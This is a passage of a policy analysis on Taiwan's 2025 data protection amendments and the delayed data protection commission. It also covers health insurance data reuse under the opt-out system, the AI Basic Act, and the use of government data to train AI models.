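In February 2025 an official told Focus Taiwan that the government would send the organic act to the legislature in the coming months, in time to set up the commission by August. According to a Control Yuan follow-up record, two legislative committees finished reviewing the bill on 28 May, but it then needed negotiations led by the Speaker. The deadline of 12 August passed with neither law in place. On 17 October the Legislative Yuan passed the PDPA amendments alone, and the president promulgated them on 11 November. The cabinet was to set the date they took effect. The law firm Baker McKenzie expected that date to fall in 2026, according to its briefing *Taiwan Amendment to Personal Data Protection Act* (2025).

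The critics got most of what they wanted on breach notices. Article 12 of the promulgated text has no harm threshold. An organisation that learns of a leak must tell the people affected, and must also report to the PDPC if the incident falls within a scope the PDPC will define. JRF had proposed a similar division, although it is not clear whether its opinion caused the change. Every organisation that learns of a leak must also contain the damage and keep records for inspection.

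The penalties are weaker for failing to notify the people affected than for failing to notify the PDPC. The PDPC can immediately fine a company NT$20,000 to NT$200,000 for not reporting a leak to it when required. If the company fails to tell its customers, the regulator must first order it to do so, and can impose a fine on the same scale only if it disobeys. Public bodies have the same duties but face no fine for neglecting either.

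Supervision of public bodies improved less than JRF had asked for, but more than JRF's description of the draft suggests. Each agency must appoint a data protection officer, who may also hold another job. Agencies may not punish staff for lawfully doing data protection work. Articles 21-1 to 21-5 create several layers of oversight. An agency reports every year to its superior agency, which audits it and passes the results to the PDPC. The cabinet, the legislature, the president's office and city and county governments have no superior agency, so they report directly to the PDPC. The PDPC may also audit any of these bodies itself.

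The difference between agencies and companies appears when something has gone wrong:

| | Public body | Company or other private body |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected violation | The PDPC may demand documents and inspect the premises | The same, and it may seize or copy evidence |
| Confirmed violation | An order to correct it by a deadline | Fines, and possibly a ban on using the data or an order to delete them |
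| Failure to correct it | The PDPC may publish the agency's name and what it did | Further fines |

Under these rules, the PDPC could send its own inspectors into the Ministry of the Interior if household records leaked from it. The 2010 law gave that task to the cabinet, of which the minister was a member. The PDPC could also publicly name a ministry that ignored its order. The legislature dropped the requirement that the violation be "serious", one of the limits JRF had objected to. But the ministry could refuse to hand over anything that another law required it to keep secret, and the section on public bodies does not apply to intelligence agencies.

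A fine on a ministry moves public money between government accounts and the officials responsible lose nothing, so the lack of fines matters less than it seems. Discipline would affect those officials personally, but the amendment leaves it to existing rules and does not let the PDPC impose it. The commission's strongest tool against a ministry is therefore publicity. This works best when the public cares about the violation, and OCF's interviewees doubted that people usually care.

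### The six-year transition for companies

The 2023 text would have put every company under the PDPC on the commission's first day. The 2025 amendment deleted that rule, and Article 51-1 instead allows a transition of up to six years. During that time, the cabinet may list groups of private bodies that stay under their ministries or local governments. The PDPC must review the list every two years with the aim of shrinking it. Companies not on the list come under the PDPC from the start.

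The government's official reasons for the delay are that the PDPA covers individuals and associations as well as companies, that these groups handle data in very different ways, and that there are too many of them to transfer at once. The Preparatory Office's slides, *114年11月11日總統公布之個人資料保護法修正重點介紹* (2026), also cite the aim of keeping supervision stable in the meantime.

Some ministries had also begun to oversee data protection better. According to the Control Yuan's record, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), created in 2022, carried out 13 inspections of online retailers in 2025. MODA had also got five more retailers to hide customers' details from delivery firms, bringing the total to eight. A new commission could lose such progress if it took over thousands of cases before hiring its staff. But the ministries still have a conflict of interest, because they promote the industries they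 inspect.

Several rules limit the harm from waiting. Companies on the list must still report qualifying leaks to the PDPC, which passes the report to the ministry in charge. Their security rules must at least match the PDPC's, though a ministry may set stricter ones. A company that disputes a ministry's decision normally appeals to the PDPC, which can use these cases to make the ministries more consistent. After another leak like iRent's, the highway authority might still decide on the fine, but the commission would now know about the case.

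The six-year transition begins when the PDPC is established, so each delay to the organic act also delays the end of the transition. If that happened in January 2027, ministries could still be supervising some companies until January 2033, more than ten years after the 2022 judgment.

A single regulator could give businesses one reading of the law, but lawyers who advise Taiwanese companies have warned that ministries, the commission and the courts may interpret the same duties differently during the transition. They have also complained that companies cannot plan properly without settled standards for matters such as de-identification, even as ministries carry out more inspections. These complaints about uncertainty are not arguments against an independent authority. In South Korea, by contrast, companies openly resisted stronger privacy rules as a threat to their competitiveness, according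 to OCF's study.

### Rules without a regulator

During 2026 the Preparatory Office worked on the regulations needed for the new law. It consulted on changes to the PDPA's enforcement rules from 22 January to 23 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Preparatory Office of the Personal Data Protection Commission closes consultation* (2026). The consultation lasted 60 days, the period JRF had wanted for the amendment itself. The office also drafted rules for auditing public bodies, which cover how often audits take place, who sits on the audit team and when an auditor must withdraw. It said that the wider modernisation of the PDPA, the further round of amendments requested in the joint statement, was still under study.

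In October 2026, the Central Election Commission's website exposed the identity numbers of 1,573 candidates. 台灣前進陣線, the group that revealed the leak, said that anyone who opened a search page automatically downloaded the file containing them. The election commission's chair apologised on 29 October, but the group complained that the chair had not explained how the candidates would learn what had leaked. It asked for checks on other government systems built by the same contractor. It also urged the parties to pass the organic act in the current session because, as the news site Newtalk reported, the PDPC still had only a Preparatory Office and the 2025 amendments had no effective date. The old law already required the election commission to notify the candidates, but no independent data protection authority could inspect the commission or order it to notify them.

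Companies were in a similar position. On 12 November an official at MODA said hackers using AI had recently attacked more than ten companies and exposed about eight million records. Firms such as the travel agency ezTravel and Bank SinoPac still had to notify the ministry in charge of their industry, which then informed the Preparatory Office (謝, 2026, *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩*). Six days later the Executive Yuan asked the ministries to make the companies warn their customers, Newtalk reported. Under Article 12 of the 2025 text, companies would report such leaks directly to the PDPC.

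## Reuse of public data and AI training, 2024 to 2026

OCF campaigns for open government data so that citizens can see what the government does. This goal is compatible with its objections to some of the ways the state reuses data. A ministry's budget or a bus timetable serves the goal, but a record of who took which bus exposes citizens' movements.

### What OCF has said about reuse

OCF wants the government to publish more non-personal data. The joint statement of February 2025 asked the government to promote open data and open-source software, arguing that openness makes digital projects more resilient and easier for the public to supervise.

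In the same statement, the groups asked for rules giving people control over their identifiable health records, covering at least the health ministry's data, health insurance data, and hospitals' medical records and test results. They said patients should give informed consent, be able to withdraw it, and keep control of their data afterwards, which in the Chinese text means having the use stopped and the data deleted. The groups cited the 2022 judgment and the Declaration of Taipei, the World Medical Association's ethical guidance on health databases. By asking for prior consent, they went further than the court, which had required only an opt-out.

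OCF's position on de-identified data is less definite. In a 2024 study, it raised a concern about MODA's guidelines on "data altruism", the voluntary sharing of data for the public good. According to the study, an organisation that has de-identified personal data no longer has to notify people or obtain their consent. OCF described the guidelines as part of a wider policy of releasing data for business use, including planned "data marketplaces" in finance, education and medicine, and questioned whether privacy protection had kept up.

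On OCF's reading of the guidelines, a travel card company, for example, would not have to tell passengers if it replaced their card numbers with codes and donated a year of journeys to traffic research. A passenger's colleague who knew where they lived and worked could probably still find their journeys in the file, including any to a clinic. According to the study, better technology makes such matches easier, and vulnerable groups face the greatest risk. One campaigner told OCF that sexual minorities and people with HIV were especially worried. The study's chapter on Taiwan proposes neither a ban on reusing de-identified data nor a standard for how much information an organisation must remove.

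On AI, the joint statement concentrated on systems that public bodies develop or use. Before using one, a public body should publish:

- its legal basis;
- how the developers trained the model, and the types and sources of the training data;
- where the body will use the system and how far it will influence decisions;
- how the body assessed the effects on human rights, with civil society taking part, and what it concluded.

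The groups also wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and a ban on high-risk systems that could not meet human rights standards. Under these demands, a benefit claimant could find out what data lay behind a model that scored their application, but nobody could find out which ministry reports a company had used to train a commercial chatbot. The statement does not address whether companies should be free to train models on open government data. OCF's support for open data, which can normally be used for any purpose, suggests, but does not establish, that it would accept this.

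### The opt-out and the health data law

The health ministry proposed a bill on health and welfare data in March 2024. According to OCF's study, campaigners thought it protected privacy poorly, mainly because it had no way to tell people when their data was used. The government later proposed a narrower bill on health insurance data, which the legislature had not passed by the court's deadline of 12 August 2025.

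The NHIA therefore opened the opt-out under interim rules. People could withhold all their records from secondary use or only certain types (claims, test results, medical images, care programmes and enrolment data), according to the Q&A the NHIA published that day. The agency had 30 days to process a request. According to its notice to applicants, requests made in the first half of a month took effect on the 20th, and later ones on the 5th of the following month. Research that had already used the records was unaffected.

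For everyone who stayed in, the NHIA kept the existing approval process and required researchers to work at designated sites and take out only statistical results. It also withheld data on rare cases. If this rule covers rare diseases, it would protect someone like the retired teacher with Wilson's disease in the earlier example.

The legislature passed the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025) on 2 December 2025. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to 東森美洲電視's *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026). It meets the joint statement's demands only in part:

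| Demand in the joint statement | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Informed consent | Silence counts as consent |
| A right to stop the use | Yes, for all or part of a person's records, with exceptions |
| A right to deletion | None |
| Rules for hospital records as well | Covers only data that the NHIA collected to run the insurance |

After the Act took effect, people had 30 days to opt out before the authorities could accept new research applications. This pause on new applications ended in early September 2026. It did not apply to agencies seeking data for their statutory duties, and researchers with approved projects could continue under the new rules. Anyone who had not opted out by the end of the 30 days was treated as having consented, though people may still opt out at any time.

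This deemed consent is weaker than the informed consent the groups wanted, because it counts people who have never heard of the law as consenting. The Act requires the authorities to publicise the opt-out and regularly publish lists of approved projects and reports on their results, but not to tell individuals that a project has used their records. The campaigners' complaint about the 2024 bill therefore still applies.

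Even after a person opts out, the NHIA still sends coded copies of their records to the health ministry for the ministry's own database. Government agencies can also obtain the records for their statutory duties, and courts, prosecutors and the Control Yuan can obtain them under their own procedures. Agencies may also apply for records to prevent imminent danger to people or property, but they must publish their reasons.

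The health ministry and the NHIA each convene a committee to review research applications, and at least half of its members must come from outside government. A separate advisory council handles disputes over opt-outs. Experts, lay members and representatives of human rights and patient groups must make up at least three-quarters of the council, but the health ministry appoints them all. Because the ministry also runs one of the databases, neither the committees nor the council provides outside supervision of the institutions that hold the data. The PDPC would provide it, but does not yet exist.

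Researchers have a substantial case for keeping most people in the database. The NHIA counts more than 9,000 papers based on its data. 陳 and 蔡 (2024), of National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics centre, write that linking insurance claims to cancer and death records made research more useful and policy more precise. The health ministry says an ageing population, more chronic illness and rising costs increase the value of such research. In a rival bill, one group of legislators cited AI as a reason the uses of health insurance data were growing, according to 衛生福利部's *審查「全民健康保險資料管理條例草案」等7案* (2025).

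Claims are not ideal for training AI, however, because a model may learn billing patterns as well as patterns of illness. *健康資料與生成式AI研究倫理* (王, 2025) summarises a workshop at the same hospital where one chair warned against excessively strict ethics rules. The hospital's vice-superintendent also said that claims need cleaning and may be inaccurate because hospitals create them for billing, and that biased sources can make an AI system's output unreliable.

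### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, mainly sets principles for government policy. The privacy principle, one of seven in Article 4, requires the protection of personal data and "data minimisation", which means collecting and using no more data than a task needs. It also requires the government to promote the opening and reuse of "non-sensitive data", as far as the constitutional right to privacy allows.

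The Act does not define "non-sensitive". TAHR's *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* criticised an earlier draft and took the term to mean everything outside the PDPA's five sensitive categories. On that reading, home addresses and incomes would be non-sensitive, although the PDPA protects them as personal data. TAHR also feared that a clause against hindering new technology would place the AI law above the PDPA. In the final text, Article 11 gives priority to new technology when laws conflict, but only if the result respects the principles in Article 4. This weakens TAHR's reading but does not rule it out. TAHR made these criticisms in its own name, and they are not evidence of OCF's view.

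Other articles direct the government to make more data available for AI, and ministries to consult the data protection authority on avoiding unnecessary use of personal data. Public bodies that use AI must assess the risks, plan how to deal with them, and adopt rules or internal controls. Unlike the joint statement, the Act does not require them to publish these assessments, disclose their training data or involve civil society.

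### The draft data innovation law

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' (MODA) draft data innovation law would set procedures for carrying out the general aim of making data available. The ministry consulted on the draft from 16 June to 15 August 2025 and sent it to the Executive Yuan in March 2026. As of June 2026, the ministry's progress page, *Data Innovation & Utilization Act (Draft)*, listed no later step.

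The draft distinguishes open data, which anyone may use for any purpose, from shared data, which the holder supplies on conditions. An agency would normally have to offer information as open data if it had already published it or released it on request. It could refuse if offering the data would obstruct its work or infringe someone's rights or secrets, or for another legitimate reason. A standard licence would allow use in AI development free of charge.

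Article 4 leaves personal data under the PDPA, so the draft would not itself create a right to publish or share them. The PDPA's weaknesses would therefore apply to the draft too. Agencies could ask one another for data to cut costs, improve services or prepare policy, and could make regular sharing agreements that specify safeguards for the people affected. If the data were personal, whether the transfer was lawful would still depend on the broad grounds in Article 16 of the PDPA. If two ministries disagreed about sharing, the Executive Yuan would decide as their common superior. The draft gives the people in the records no part in that decision, and does not require ministries to publish their agreements.

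The draft would also protect officials who break the law while opening data, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. MODA argues that officials who fear punishment will avoid publishing anything. A clerk who, through ordinary carelessness, published a spreadsheet with a hidden column of identity numbers would face no civil, criminal or disciplinary liability. Victims could still claim compensation from the agency, but the agency would face no fine. The protection makes sense for harmless errors in a timetable, but for personal data it would weaken one of the few penalties that affect individuals.

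The draft would also give a statutory basis to data altruism, in which public bodies and non-profit organisations could collect donated data and pass them to users who pursue a public benefit. MODA modelled the definition on the European Union's Data Governance Act but left out its requirement that people consent to the sharing of their personal data. Sharing need only be voluntary and unpaid, and the donor may be a company or agency that holds data about other people. According to the notes to the draft, the PDPA would still determine whether any use of personal data was lawful. OCF's concern would therefore remain for data that the holder considers de-identified.

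OCF's main statements on data do not include its view of the draft. The 2024 study and the joint statement predate the draft, and Tang, OCF's research manager, does not discuss it in the interview with Prokscha. OCF may have commented elsewhere, including in MODA's consultation.

### Which data can reach an AI developer

Hospitals send patients' medical data, such as blood test results, to the NHIA. The 2025 Act bars commercial use of this data and allows only public bodies, medical and academic institutions, and organisations commissioned by the government to apply for it. An AI company therefore cannot apply unless the government commissions it. The restriction matters because in 2021 the NHIA proposed giving the biotechnology industry the records of 3.5 million dead people, according to OCF's study.

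A university, however, could apply to train a model that predicts diabetes. If the review committee agreed and the patient had not opted out, the researchers could use the record at a designated site and take away only results that identify nobody, directly or indirectly. A trained model is a difficult case because it may retain parts of its training data. The NHIA allows researchers to remove aggregate data and statistical results, but neither the Act nor 健保署's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025) explains whether a model counts as either. The Act leaves the list of prohibited items to ministry regulations. It also requires researchers to pay a share into the insurance fund if their results bring industrial benefits within 15 years, so a non-commercial application may still lead to a commercial product.

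A company might also work on the data as the government's partner. TAHR reported that the NHIA planned to develop a diabetes risk model with Google, and questioned where the training data would come from. If the NHIA treated such a project as part of running the insurance, the project would not count as secondary use and the patient's opt-out would not apply. The disclosure demanded in the joint statement would help here, because the NHIA would have to publish the legal basis and the source of the data.

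Neither the 2025 Act nor the opt-out covers the hospital's own copy of the test result. Under the draft data innovation law, the hospital could donate a de-identified version to a data altruism organisation, and a company with a public-interest project might then receive it. The hospital would have to judge whether it had removed enough identifying information to satisfy the PDPA. The health ministry, which regulates the hospital, could investigate afterwards, but no committee would have to approve the transfer first.

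The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) launched the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus in December 2025 to give developers text in traditional Chinese that reflects Taiwan's culture and views. The corpus has grown to more than 1.2 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, according to the ministry's *Government Supports AI Through Open Data*. The ministries of culture, defence and transport have contributed archives, policy documents and research reports. Applicants for access include Google and TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model project.

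The transport ministry can therefore contribute its report, and Google can apply to use it in training. No ethics committee has to consider the request, and there is little reason for one to do so if the report contains only accident statistics. If an appendix names injured drivers, the PDPA applies and the ministry must have a lawful basis for releasing those details. In practice, the ministry's staff have to find the names before they release the report. MODA's announcement does not describe any further screening for personal data. A mistake would be hard to reverse, since deleting a file from the corpus does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

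The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has a strong case for the corpus where the text contains no personal information. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so 1.2 billion will add little text, but official archives may contain local knowledge that is scarce elsewhere. In *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization Released*, MODA also argues that standard licences and regular sharing would help developers and improve public services. Clear licences would serve OCF's aims too, because journalists and civic programmers could use the same data as Google.

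### OCF's influence on the ministry

OCF had hoped to influence these choices from within. Tang told Prokscha that MODA was very open to dialogue when it began in 2022, and that its participatory attitude suited Taiwan's civic programmers. Tang said the ministry then leaned towards innovation and the data economy, and saw its job as promoting digital development more than digital rights. OCF still attends some meetings and gives feedback, Tang said, but "real policy change remains limited". Tang thought fear of falling behind in global competition left less room to discuss rights.

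This is one participant's account, and Tang did not say which of OCF's proposals MODA had rejected. The laws passed since the joint statement are broadly consistent with that account. The AI Basic Act omits the disclosures that OCF and its allies asked for, and the Constitutional Court had already ordered the opt-out, the main gain on health data.
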